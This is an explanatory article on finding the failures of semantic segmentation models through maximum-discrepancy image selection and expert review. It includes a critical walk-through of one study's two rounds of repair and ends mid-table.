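# Selecting failure cases for expert review to improve the robustness of segmentation and other vision models

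## Segmentation models and why their failures are hard to find

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. Image classification gives one label to a whole picture and object detection draws a box around each object, whereas segmentation traces the objects themselves. Driving systems use it to tell road from pavement, and medical software uses it to outline organs and tumours. Neural networks now dominate the task, and *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports that their scores on the older public benchmarks have nearly stopped rising. The same networks still fail badly on some photographs from outside those benchmarks. Finding and correcting these failures takes a lot of human work, because someone has to look at a prediction to know that it is wrong and draw the correct answer before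 the model can learn from it. One line of research tries to keep this work to a minimum.

### What a segmentation model does

A segmentation model takes in an image as a grid of colour values and outputs a second grid of the same size, with a class number in each cell. PASCAL VOC, a benchmark used throughout this literature, has twenty classes: person, six animals, seven vehicles and six indoor objects. Under the rules in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012), the model labels each cell with a number from 1 to 20 for the class of the object there, or 0 for "background", which means anything else. The cells with the same class number form that class's mask.

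Internally the network computes, for every pixel, a probability for each of the 21 labels, and the output grid keeps the most probable one. Training adjusts the network's weights, which usually number in the millions. The usual procedure compares the probabilities with a mask that a person drew, computes a loss (a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

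$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the weights of an already trained model, using new examples and usually a small learning rate. The architecture and the list of classes normally stay the same. Because the model uses the same weights for every image, a correction learned from one photograph of a car can change its predictions on other photographs of cars. This is why a few examples might repair a model, but the same steps can also damage performance on earlier data, which researchers call forgetting.

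### Scoring a prediction

The standard score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it divides the overlap of the predicted mask and the human mask by the area that the two cover together. In terms of pixels, with TP for those that both masks contain, FP for those only in the prediction and FN for those only in the human mask:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

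The mIoU is the mean intersection over union (IoU) across all classes, and 1 is a perfect match. The Dice score, the usual measure in medical segmentation, is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two mask sizes.

Suppose a person has marked 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image as car and the other 80 as background. The model also marks 20 pixels as car, but only 15 of them are right.

| Class | Human mask | Predicted mask | Overlap | Union | IoU | Dice |
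|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Background | 80 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The mIoU is 0.74 and the mean Dice score is 0.84, while 90 of the 100 pixels are labeled correctly. A model that labeled every pixel as background would still get 80 pixels right, but its IoU for car would be 0 and its mIoU would be 0.40. This is why the field moved away from plain pixel accuracy.

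Dice and IoU always agree on which of two predictions for a single mask is better, since Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), but their averages over several images can disagree. A model with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images has a lower mean IoU than a model with 1.0 and 0.1, but a higher mean Dice. A gain in Dice from a medical paper is therefore not interchangeable with a gain in mIoU from a street-scene paper.

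### Why a high score can hide failures

The most obvious reason is that validation sets are small. The segmentation part of PASCAL VOC 2012 has 1,464 training images and 1,449 validation images. (Yan and colleagues give 1,149 for validation, apparently a misprint, as the official kit's table gives 1,449.) Suppose a kind of scene appears once in 2,000 photographs. A random sample of 1,449 has a roughly even chance of containing no example, in which case a model could fail on every such scene without lowering its score.

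Segmentation datasets are small because pixel labels are slow to make. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate from the organisers of PASCAL VOC that outlining an object can take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. In that benchmark, 11,540 training and validation images have class tags and boxes, but only 2,913 have masks. The annotators also deliberately excluded some hard material from scoring, including a five-pixel band along object borders and objects that were ambiguous, heavily occluded or too small to mark.

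Researchers reuse benchmark datasets for years. Each time a team keeps the design choice that scores best on the validation images, the model can become slightly more tailored to that benchmark. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard image classification benchmark, following the original protocol, and a broad range of classifiers lost between 11% and 14% in accuracy. The new images may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove overfitting, but the old scores were a poor guide to performance on the new images. Benchmarks can also reward shortcuts. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) attributes many real-world failures to models that rely on colour or texture instead of the object's true outline. It reports that human corrections raised mIoU by up to 9 points on difficult cubemap images (views projected onto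 the faces of a cube). That is a best case, but it gives an idea of how much error a benchmark can miss even when a model scores well on it.

Uneven classes make failures even harder to find. People appear in 445 of the PASCAL VOC validation images, cows in 71 and sheep in 57. The mIoU gives each class equal weight, so sheep count as much as people, but 57 images can't cover the ways a sheep may look.

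Objects also differ greatly in size, and most benchmarks give large ones more weight because they compute mIoU by adding up pixels over the whole dataset before dividing. Suppose a test set has two trucks in separate images. The model finds 95,000 of the 100,000 pixels in the first truck and misses the second, a distant truck of 1,000 pixels. With no false positives, the dataset-level IoU for truck is 95,000/101,000, or 0.94, while the average of the two images' scores is 0.475. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, measured this effect by training 15 networks from scratch and evaluating them on 12 datasets. On trucks in Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, DeepLabV3 scored 81.5% and UNet 65.6% by the dataset-level formula, but 53.9% and 53.0% when averaged image by image. Most of DeepLabV3's lead on the dataset-level score came from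 large trucks close to the camera.

On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, the 15 networks' image-by-image scores ranged from 46% to 60%. But when Wang and colleagues averaged only the worst 1% of images containing each class, every network scored 0%. This figure needs some caution, because the worst 1% is a single image for a class that appears in fewer than 200 images, and the researchers found that wrong human labels cause some of the zeros. Even so, networks with better averages did no better on this worst-case measure. Some of the weakness on small objects can be fixed without new labels. Changing only the loss function raised the image-by-image class average by nearly 3 points on Cityscapes and about 7 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. A team that plans to pay for labels should probably try that first.

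### Four things called failure

Here, a failure case is an image on which the target model (the model being repaired) makes a prediction that a person judges bad or that scores badly against a human label. The threshold for "bad" is a choice, and failures include errors that need different treatment.

The model may give an object the wrong class, such as labelling a cow as a horse. *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) separates confusion between similar classes, such as two animals, from confusion between unrelated ones. Labelled examples of the confused classes are the natural way to fix both.

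In a boundary error, the model finds the right object and labels it correctly, but the mask spills over the edge or stops short of it. The same error lowers IoU much more for small objects than for large ones. Removing two pixels from every side of a 100 × 100 object still leaves an IoU of 0.92, while doing the same to a 10 × 10 object leaves 0.36. *Boundary IoU* (2021) therefore proposes a score that is more sensitive to edge quality, and recommends taking the lower of that score and ordinary IoU. When the exact edge matters, as with a tumour next to a blood vessel, a fairly high IoU is weak evidence that the mask is accurate enough.

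A model can also miss an object and label it as background. Missing a small object barely lowers a dataset-level score, as the distant truck showed, but a missed pedestrian may be the worst error a driving system can make. How often each type of error occurs depends on the model and the task. *SPiXSeg* (2026) gives a breakdown for a model that outlines whichever object a phrase describes. Of the 7.0 points of IoU that the model itself lost, 3.9 were due to outlining a different object or none at all, and 2.2 were due to masks that covered the correct object but left out parts of it or included too much. These proportions may not carry over to segmentation into fixed classes.

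Finally, an image may contain none of the model's classes. Yan and colleagues collected their images from the web without cleaning them, and expected elephants and cartoons to turn up among those their method selected. PASCAL VOC has no elephant class, so under its rules an elephant should be labeled as background, but a model trained on cows and horses may well label it as one of them. More cow masks won't fix this, because they only teach the model what cows look like. The fix is to add an elephant class, train on elephant images labeled as background, or use a separate check that rejects images outside the model's competence. Yan and colleagues left such images out of their evaluation. That is reasonable for comparing models on the twenty classes, but the resulting failure rate does not cover images of other objects.

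### The loop, and how it differs from active learning

The methods in the rest of the literature are variations on a loop. It starts with a pool, a large set of unlabelled images, often from the web; Yan and colleagues used more than 100,000. A selection rule picks the images most likely to expose errors in the target model, for instance because another model's predictions differ from the target's, or because the target's own predictions are uncertain. People then screen the selected images by judging the quality of each prediction, without drawing anything, and discarding images that don't belong. For the worst predictions that remain, annotators make pixel labels, drawing the correct mask by hand or correcting a proposed one. Engineers fine-tune the target model on these images, usually mixed with older training data, and test the result on images that nobody reviewed. They can repeat the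 loop with the improved model.

Much of this resembles active learning, in which a model trains in rounds and its current state determines which examples people label next. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the common approach as selecting samples the model can't handle, having people label them, and training on the labels. Screening is needed because, as the survey warns, unlabelled data usually contain faulty samples, which do the most harm when the selection rule mistakes them for key examples.

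Active learning usually begins with a weak model and a small labelled set, and tries to reach a good average score with few labels. The loop for finding failures begins with a model that is already strong, and tries to find its rare errors. If a weak model fails on 40% of images, a random 100 will contain about 40 failures, so a selection rule can find at most two and a half times as many. If a strong model fails on one image in 200, a random 100 will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and collecting 100 failures by chance would mean checking about 20,000 images. A good selection rule can therefore improve on random selection far more when failures are rare, although selecting them is also harder.

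If the loop fixed all those rare failures, raising each from an IoU of 0.2 to 0.8, the average over ordinary images would rise by only 0.003, which could easily be lost in the variation between training runs. Researchers therefore can't tell from a flat benchmark score whether fine-tuning repaired the failures. To show an improvement, they need a test set that contains failures, which brings back the problem of how to choose it.

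Any version of the loop is worth running only if its selection rule finds failures more often than a random draw of the same size from the same pool, and the repair also improves the model on images that nobody reviewed. If the model fails on one image in 200, a pool of a million images holds about 5,000 failures. If reviewers label 100 of them and the model improves only on those, about 4,900 remain.

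## One complete round of finding and repairing failures

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Troubleshooting image segmentation models with human-in-the-loop*, took a segmentation model through two full rounds of finding and repairing failures, starting from a pool of web photographs and ending with a repaired network. This is a different team from the one that measured how large trucks inflate a model's score. They published enough numbers at each step to redo most of the arithmetic, and doing so leads in places to more modest conclusions than theirs.

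This study introduced the procedure to segmentation. In an August 2021 survey of human-in-the-loop methods, Wu and colleagues found few attempts to expose the failures of strong segmentation models and use them to repair the models, and gave an early version of this study as their example. The idea came from image quality assessment, the task of predicting how good a picture looks to people. In *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Wang and Ma (2020) selected images on which models disagreed, asked people to rate them, and fine-tuned on the ratings. In March 2021, Yan and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the segmentation study, wrote that they were testing whether segmentation models could learn from images selected this way.

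The models in the study date from 2017 and 2018. Newer networks would start from higher scores and probably fail on different photographs, so the absolute numbers below are a poor guide to current systems. Recent work still uses similar steps. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) also used human corrections of a model's masks to repair it, and *Evolving Error States* (2026), on outlining lesions in ultrasound images, retrains on a mixture of failures and original data.

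### The target model, the competing models and the pool

The target model was a version of DeepLabV3Plus, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*. Its encoder condenses the image into a coarse map of features, and its decoder combines that map with finer detail from the network's early layers to recover the edges of objects. In the paper's tests, the decoder raised the validation mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 77.21% to 78.85%. The encoder contains an interchangeable backbone, a network usually pretrained to classify images. Wang and colleagues used one called DRN.

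Disagreement was measured between the target model and five competitors: DeepLabV3Plus with a different backbone (ResNet101), its predecessor DeepLabV3 (also with ResNet101), DFN, and two versions of Light-Weight RefineNet (with ResNet50 and MobileNetV2). All six models, including the target, had public weights trained on PASCAL VOC. Their validation scores ranged from 0.7125 to 0.8037, and the target ranked second with 0.7887.

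A useful competitor is strong and differs from the target in design. When a weak model disagrees with the target, the weak model is often the one that is wrong. Light-Weight RefineNet with MobileNetV2, for example, was nearly 8 points behind the target on validation. Comparing the target with a model of nearly the same design can miss mistakes they share. If DeepLabV3Plus makes the same mistake with both backbones, only the other competitors can flag the image for review.

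To build the pool, the researchers searched the web for the twenty class names of PASCAL VOC and combinations of them. They kept all the images they found, more than 40,000, or about fourteen times the number of training and validation images with masks in the benchmark. These photographs vary more than those in PASCAL VOC, but they are still ones that people chose to put online. Images from a car's camera or a hospital scanner are different, so the study's claims about the real world apply only to web photographs of twenty kinds of object.

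### From 40,000 images to 100

All six models first predicted masks for the pool, which took computing time but no human work. For each class and each competing model, the selection rule then picked the 25 images on which the competitor's prediction differed most from the target's, leaving out images where the object was unusually large or small. It did this twice, grouping the images first by the classes the target predicted and then by the classes the competitor predicted. This allowed up to 2 × 5 × 20 × 25 = 5,000 picks, but the rule often picked the same image more than once, so each round produced between 1,500 and 2,000 different candidates. The first round had 1,843, less than 5% of the pool.

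When two models disagree about a pixel, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Many candidates therefore showed a good prediction from the target and a bad one from the competitor. Others contained none of the twenty classes, since nobody had cleaned the pool. Three volunteer graduate students with a background in computer vision screened all the candidates. Each saw an image next to the target's prediction and rated the prediction by eye on a slider from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"), without a correct mask for comparison.

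Any of the three students could remove an image that fell outside the twenty classes or had inappropriate content by giving it a mark that counted as an infinitely high score. The researchers averaged the scores and kept the 100 images with the lowest averages. Three whole-number scores can produce only thirteen different averages, so many images tied, and the cutoff at 100 may well have separated images with the same average.

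The same students then drew the correct masks, following the PASCAL VOC guidelines. Each took a third of the images. Afterwards they checked one another's masks, marked the location and type of any errors they saw, and discussed the few cases that remained ambiguous.

### Fine-tuning on the failures and the original data

Fine-tuning on 100 unusual images alone would risk making the model forget what it had learned, so the researchers mixed them with the 1,464 original training images. In the second round, they combined the 200 new images from both rounds with the original set. Wang and colleagues report no extra weighting for the new images. If they sampled evenly, about one training image in sixteen was new in the first round and one in eight in the second. Wang and Ma had filled half of every training batch with new examples, which gives those examples more influence on the model.

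The mixture may also have contained a smaller share of the old training data than it seems. Chen and colleagues trained DeepLabV3Plus on 10,582 images, the original 1,464 plus others with masks from another source. If the target model's public weights came from training on the larger set, fine-tuning reused only about a seventh of the images the model had seen. The small loss on the validation set, reported below, suggests that this did little harm.

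Each round ran for at most 80 passes through the data. The researchers tried three starting learning rates, 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001, and kept the one that gave the highest validation mIoU. The largest is 70 times smaller than Chen and colleagues' starting rate of 0.007.

*Evolving Error States* looked for failures only among images that already had labels. It collected the training images on which its first model had a Dice score below 0.7 and used each one an extra time alongside the full training set. Severe failures were sparse in the training set, so it also damaged correct masks, by removing parts or adding false regions, to give the repair stage enough errors to learn from. Searching a large unlabelled pool is another way to get more failures, and these are real, but people have to review them.

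### What the reviewing cost

Screening took about 7 seconds per image and pixel labelling about 135 seconds. Wang and colleagues used these averages to compare their first round with labelling every candidate:

$$1{,}843 \times 135\ \text{s} = 69.11\ \text{h}$$

$$1{,}843 \times 7\ \text{s} + 100 \times 135\ \text{s} = 7.33\ \text{h}$$

They conclude that screening cut the time needed by a factor of about ten. But three students scored each image, so if 7 seconds is one student's time, screening took three times as much student time as their formula assumes. The formula also prints its last term as "100 s", but the total of 7.33 hours is correct only with 135 seconds for each of the 100 labels.

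| Procedure | Screening | Pixel labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all 1,843 candidates | none | 69.11 h | 69.11 h |
| Screen, if 7 s covers all three students; label 100 | 3.58 h | 3.75 h | 7.33 h |
| Screen, if 7 s is per student; label 100 | 10.75 h | 3.75 h | 14.50 h |

On the second reading the time saving is nearly fivefold rather than tenfold, which is still large. But the comparison favours screening, because labelling every candidate produces 1,843 labelled images and screening first produces only 100. A team with 7.33 hours could instead label about 195 unscreened candidates, and with 14.50 hours about 385. Screening is worth the time if training on the worst 100 candidates improves the model more than training on those 195 or 385, which the study didn't test. I expect it does when most candidates are false alarms, but I doubt it when most are real failures.

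### Scores after each round

After each round, the researchers tested the repair by running the selection again with the updated target model and taking 30 of the new candidates as a test set. They couldn't judge the repair from the benchmark's validation set, or from the 100 labelled images, which the model had trained on. For the test set, they removed images outside the twenty classes, allowed at most four images with the same main object, and excluded everything the model had trained on. They didn't use the students' quality scores here, because picking the model's worst predictions would have biased the test against it.

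This gave one test set before any fine-tuning, one after the first round and one after the second. The competing models kept their original weights, so each has a single validation score.

| Model | Validation mIoU | Test set 1 (before) | Test set 2 (after round 1) | Test set 3 (after round 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.8037 | 0.1349 | 0.1054 | 0.1365 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet101 | 0.7795 | 0.1589 | 0.1255 | 0.1791 |
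| DeepLabV3Plus, ResNet101 | 0.7843 | 0.2555 | 0.1978 | 0.1483 |
| Light-Weight RefineNet, ResNet50 | 0.7710 | 0.1740 | 0.1431 | 0.2014 |
| Light-Weight RefineNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.7125 | 0.1325 | 0.1194 | 0.1678 |
| Average of these five | 0.7702 | 0.1712 | 0.1382 | 0.1666 |
| Target: DeepLabV3Plus, DRN | 0.7887, then 0.7827 and 0.7828 | 0.1759 | 0.2436 | 0.4233 |

All six models did very badly on the first test set. DFN, the best on the validation set, came fifth. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with ten models and 833 selected images. Every model scored above 0.6 on PASCAL VOC, but about 85% of the scores on the selected images were below 0.6. The images were almost as hard for models that had not been used to choose them, which helps to explain why all six models did badly on the first test set.

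The target's mIoU then rose from 0.1759 to 0.2436 after the first round and to 0.4233 after the second. It was ahead of every competing model after the first round and scored more than twice as high as the best of them after the second. Wang and colleagues describe the second gain as "around 18%", meaning 18 points of mIoU, which is a relative increase of about 74%.

The validation score fell by only 0.006. The researchers used this same score to choose the learning rate, so the true drop on ordinary images may be slightly larger, though the bias is probably small because they compared only three rates. They therefore tuned the rate to preserve the model's existing performance, and another rate might have repaired more failures.

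### The comparison with entropy, and the cars

One experiment in the study is meant to vary only how images are chosen. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the target model for one round on the images with the highest entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is, using the same budget and settings as for their own repaired model. They then selected the images on which the two models disagreed most and scored both against human labels. The model repaired with disagreement images reached an mIoU of 26.53%, against 19.65% for the one fine-tuned on high-entropy images.

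Both scores are low because the test images were the most disputed ones. Selection by disagreement scored 6.88 points higher than selection by entropy, but each method was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The entropy method took the images with the largest entropy, while the disagreement method also spread its picks over classes and object sizes. Part of the gap may come from that variety, which could be added to entropy selection too.

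The 100 images of the first round included ten of cars. After fine-tuning on these, the target model was visibly better on other car photographs from unusual viewpoints, none of which had been in its training data. If ten examples can correct the model on a whole kind of view, reviewers need to find only a few failures of each kind. But the evidence is a row of pictures that the researchers chose. They didn't count how many unusual car views improved or check whether ordinary cars got worse.

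### How far the scores support the repair

The target's score rises from 0.18 to 0.42 in the results table, but the two scores come from different images, so the rise doesn't measure improvement alone. DeepLabV3Plus with ResNet101, a competing model, scored 0.2555, 0.1978 and 0.1483 on the three test sets with unchanged weights, so its decline reflects only the choice of images. Only comparisons within one test set avoid this problem.

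Such comparisons have a different weakness in how their images are selected. Suppose all six models mislabel cars seen from above, and the new labels correct this error in the target. The other five still get those cars wrong, so the images now cause strong disagreement and enter the next test set, where the target scores well on them. Failures that all six models still share in the same form cause no disagreement and stay out. The test set therefore favors the target's newest successes, and the target's score can rise a lot even if the repair reached only a small part of the pool. The selection can also lower the target's score. The target takes part in every comparison and each competitor in only a fifth of them, so errors peculiar to the target have more chances to enter the set. The published numbers don't show which effect is larger, so Wang and colleagues' description of these test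 sets as "unbiased" is too strong.

Thirty images are also very few for a score that averages over 21 labels. If the researchers calculated mIoU over the whole set in the usual way, each label contributes at most 1/21, or 0.048, and many labels would depend on one or two photographs. After the first round, the target model led the best competing model by 0.046, which is less than the effect of one label going from completely wrong to completely right. After the second round the lead was 0.222, more than the effect of four such changes, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

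Wang and colleagues tried to show that the size of the test set didn't matter. They ranked the six models using between 20 and 39 images and compared each ranking with the one from 40 images. The rankings were stable above 25 images. But the smaller sets are subsets of the larger one, so some agreement is expected, and a stable ranking doesn't show how precise the scores are. They also write that the fine-tuned target always came first on the first test set. In their table it is second on that set, well behind DeepLabV3Plus with ResNet101, so they probably meant one of the later sets.

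The researchers did not score the original target model on the second and third test sets. This would have taken little extra work, since the masks already existed, and would have compared the model before and after repair on the same images. They compared some of the two models' predictions on these sets visually and found the repaired model better, but they give no numbers.

The competing models also received no new labels. They help show how hard each test set is, but a lead over them doesn't show that the target improved by learning from its own failures in particular. The target also had 100 and then 200 extra images from the web, masks from annotators who may also have labelled the test images, and up to 80 further passes through the old data in each round. Perhaps any web images would have helped, or the target learned the annotators' habits in drawing masks.

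Wang and Ma had tested one of these possibilities a year earlier by giving a version of their quality model more training on the old data and no new ratings. On one of their standard test sets, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.861 to 0.870 without the new ratings and to 0.872 with them. They concluded that the extra training on old data explained most of the gain on the standard sets, so they claimed only that their method made the model more robust without harming its performance on earlier data.

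They also used the competing models to check for overfitting, meaning that the target had adapted too closely to its new examples. When most of the competitors scored higher on the third set of selected images than on the second, while the target's score stayed flat, they took this as a signal to stop. In the segmentation study, four of the five competing models also scored higher on the third set than on the second. The target improved far more than any of them, so overfitting is a weaker explanation there. The researchers expected further rounds to bring further gains, but they were extrapolating from two data points.

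The most important missing control is a copy of the target fine-tuned on 100 randomly chosen web images. With the same image source, annotators and training schedule, a difference between this copy and the copy fine-tuned on the selected images would have measured what selection added. The masks would have taken 3.75 hours at 135 seconds each. The entropy experiment partly fills this gap because both of its copies received new labels, but it doesn't show whether either method was better than random selection.

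Even with these caveats, the experiment shows that 200 reviewed images improved the target model on other difficult images while preserving most of its old performance. The five competing models averaged 0.1712 on the first test set and 0.1666 on the third, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. The target went from matching the competitors' average before the repair to scoring 0.26 above it on photographs it had never trained on, and it lost only 0.006 on the validation set. The experiment doesn't establish that choosing the images by disagreement caused the improvement, or how many of the pool's failures disappeared. Even after two rounds, the target scored 0.4233, well below the 0.6 threshold under which Yan and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure.

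## Selecting images on which models disagree

The repair study used maximum discrepancy (MAD) selection, which picks the photographs on which other models' predictions differ most from the target model's. This method needs no human labels, but it can't find mistakes that the compared models all make in the same way. The number of such mistakes depends on which models are compared.

### From compilers to photographs

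Software engineers were already finding bugs by looking for disagreement between programs in the 1990s, a method they called differential testing. To test a C compiler, they generated test programs automatically and ran them through two or more comparable compilers. If the results differed, or one compiler crashed or never finished, they had probably found a bug, and they didn't need to know the correct result.

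Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, applied a related idea to models of human perception, such as those that predict how good a picture looks. They synthesised pictures to separate two models as far as possible, instead of collecting people's judgements on a fixed set. The procedure held one model's response constant while maximising and minimising the other's. This produced a pair of pictures with equal scores under the first model and very different scores under the second. If people could easily tell the two pictures apart, that counted in favour of the second model.

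Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, replaced the synthesis with a search through existing photographs. They compared eleven ImageNet classifiers on a pool of 168,000 images from Flickr. A plain comparison of labels would treat all disagreements alike, although confusing a chihuahua with another dog is a smaller mistake than calling it a watermelon. They therefore measured the distance between two labels in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. The distance is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between the labels:

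$$d_w(a, b) = \sum_{e \in \text{path}(a,b)} w(e), \qquad w(e) \propto 2^{-l}$$

Here l is the depth of the link's upper end in the hierarchy, so links near the top, where vehicles and animals separate, add much more to the distance than links between breeds. The distance between "drake" and "American coot", two water birds, is 0.0037, while the distance between "fountain" and "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times as large.

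For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, the researchers took the 30 images with the largest distance. They kept only images on which both models were at least 80% confident, and at most three with the same predicted label. Five graduate students then answered two yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,650 images, asking whether it contained the object that each model named. There are three possible outcomes:

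| Outcome | Share of the images | What the reviewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 32.9% | No failure found |
| One right, one wrong | 53.5% | A failure of one model, and a clear winner |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 13.6% | A failure of each model |

Both models could be right because some photographs show more than one object, such as guacamole in a mortar. Counting both predictions for each image, about 40% were wrong, while the same classifiers get between 15% and 27% wrong on ImageNet's validation set. The gap suggests that the selection helped find errors, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much, because the photographs come from a different source and the students accepted any object that was present. A random sample from the same pool would have shown how much the selection added.

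The ranking from the competition mostly followed the ranking by ordinary accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89. It also separated models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet: VGG16BN (73.36%) came ninth and ResNet34 (73.31%) came last. ResNet101 ranked between them, although it is four points more accurate than either on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues describe the competition as a complement to accuracy, since it compares models with one another and gives no absolute score.

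### The rule for segmentation

For segmentation, Yan and colleagues needed a measure of how far two masks differ, and they used mIoU itself. The rule computes mIoU between the two models' predictions, with no human mask involved, and chooses the image on which it is lowest:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in D} \; \text{mIoU}\big(f_i(x),\, f_j(x)\big)$$

D is the pool, and the two terms in the brackets are the masks that models i and j predict for image x.

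Take three images of 100 pixels, each with one kind of object and background.

| Image | Model A's mask | Model B's mask | Overlap | Object IoU | Background IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule chooses image 2 and will never choose image 3, whatever the photograph shows. If both models labelled a horse in image 3 as a cow, each would score 0.33 against the human mask (0 for cow, 0 for horse and 1 for background), but no reviewer would look at the image.

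A low mIoU between two models guarantees that at least one of them is wrong. One minus IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the correct mask. If s is the mIoU between the two models, and all the comparisons average over the same classes, the worse model therefore scores at most (1 + s)/2 against the correct mask. For image 2, this limit is 0.67. To guarantee that one model falls below 0.6, the threshold Yan and colleagues used for failure, the mIoU between the two predictions would have to be less than 0.2.

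Two segmentation models can hardly both be right on an image where they strongly disagree. In classification, both can be right about a photograph with two objects if each names a different one, but a correct segmentation mask must mark both objects. The remaining exceptions are images with no single correct answer, such as one showing an object that could fairly take either of two labels. If only one model is wrong, expert review of the image helps with repair only when that model is the one being repaired. If both are wrong in different ways, the image is useful whichever model is being repaired.

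The measure also determines which kinds of failure come first. If two models draw the same outline around an animal, but one labels it a cow and the other a horse, their mIoU is 0.33. If one model misses an object of only 2 pixels in a 100-pixel image, it is 0.49. If both find the same 30-pixel object in that image but disagree along its edge, so that their masks share 27 pixels, it is 0.87. Ranking images from lowest mIoU to highest therefore tends to put wrong classes and missed objects ahead of boundary errors. A team that cares about exact tumour edges would do better to use an edge-sensitive measure, such as Boundary IoU.

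### Spreading the choice over classes and sizes

Picking the lowest values from the whole pool could return hundreds of images of one confusing object. Yan and colleagues added conditions to make the failures more varied, and the full procedure works as follows:

1. All J models predict masks for every image in the pool.
2. Each ordered pair of models consists of a defender and an attacker. The images go into groups according to the classes in the defender's predictions, so a photograph with a predicted person and a predicted horse enters both groups.
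3. In each group, the procedure drops images in which the object is smaller than the first quartile or larger than the third quartile of sizes for that class.
4. It ranks the remaining images by the mIoU between defender and attacker and keeps the K lowest.
5. People label the combined set, with duplicates removed.

Which model is the defender matters when the target misses an object. If the target labels a sheep as background, the photograph does not enter the target's sheep group and may not enter any group. It becomes a candidate only when the other model is the defender and predicts a sheep. The repair study therefore selected images twice, once with each model as the defender.

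The size limits stop tiny objects from filling the list, since a few pixels can change their IoU a lot. But keeping only the middle half of sizes leaves out many ordinary objects, including the distant trucks and pedestrians that a dataset-level score already underweights. Reviewers may still see these objects if the models disagree on a moderately sized object in the same photograph. A team that cares mainly about small objects would have to change the limits.

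The number of images to label can't exceed

$$J(J-1) \times \text{number of classes} \times K$$

With ten models and the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, this bound is 1,800 for K = 1. It doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a pool ten times larger takes ten times as much computing but no more human labelling, and it gives the rule more extreme disagreements to choose from. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of models, which the repair study avoided by comparing only its target model with each competitor.

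### Ten models and 833 photographs

Yan and colleagues used their ten models to select 833 photographs, less than 1% of the pool. This was under half of the smallest possible bound because different pairs of models often chose the same photograph. At the repair study's 135 seconds per mask, labelling the 833 photographs would take about 31 hours, compared with about 3,750 hours for 100,000 images.

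Scores on these images are low, with 84.7% below 0.6. Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from the selection and how much from web photographs in general would require scores on a random sample from the same pool.

The researchers ranked the models by aggressiveness, which measures how well a model exposes the failures of others as attacker, and by resistance, which measures how well it holds up as defender. These rankings differed from the benchmark's. BlitzNet, which detects and segments objects in one network, was seventh of the ten models on PASCAL VOC, with an mIoU of 0.757, but third in aggressiveness and second in resistance. Learning to detect objects may have made it more robust. Its higher ranks may also be due to the choice of competitors, because if several similar networks share a weakness that one unusual network lacks, they will disagree with it on images where it is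 right. One model's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but either is a reason to include BlitzNet among the competitors when the target model lacks its design.

An image chosen for one pair was usually hard for the other eight models as well, so labels bought to fix one model are likely to help the next. This also shows that models tend to fail on the same images. Selecting by disagreement finds those images if the models fail in different ways but misses them if the models draw the same wrong mask. Images selected this way therefore can't be used to measure how often models make the same mistake.

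Because the competition depends on how disagreement is measured, Yan and colleagues also examined two alternatives to mIoU. Mean pixel accuracy is the share of each class's pixels that get the correct label, averaged over classes. Frequency-weighted IoU weights each class's IoU in proportion to its number of pixels. The choice of measure can change the order in which images are selected. In the examples above, the missed 2-pixel object (mIoU 0.49) ranks ahead of image 1 (0.69). Frequency-weighted IoU reverses this order, giving 0.96 for the missed object (with weights from the model that found it) and 0.74 for image 1 (with weights from model A). Mean IoU suits finding missed objects, and frequency-weighted IoU suits finding errors that cover much of the image.

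Yan and colleagues also tried the competition on WildDash, a dataset of difficult road scenes, where people picked the better of two predictions instead of drawing masks. This takes far less work and is enough to rank two models. It is less useful for repairing them, since the better prediction may still be bad, and this process produces no correct mask for the model to learn from.

### Which models to compare

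As Wang and colleagues note in their classifier study, the competition assumes that the models are reasonably good. To see what happens when they are not, take again the pool of a million images in which the target fails on 5,000, and suppose that two models never make the same mistake by chance.

| Competing model | Disputed images | Disputed images where the target fails | Target failures that cause no dispute |
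|---|---|---|---|
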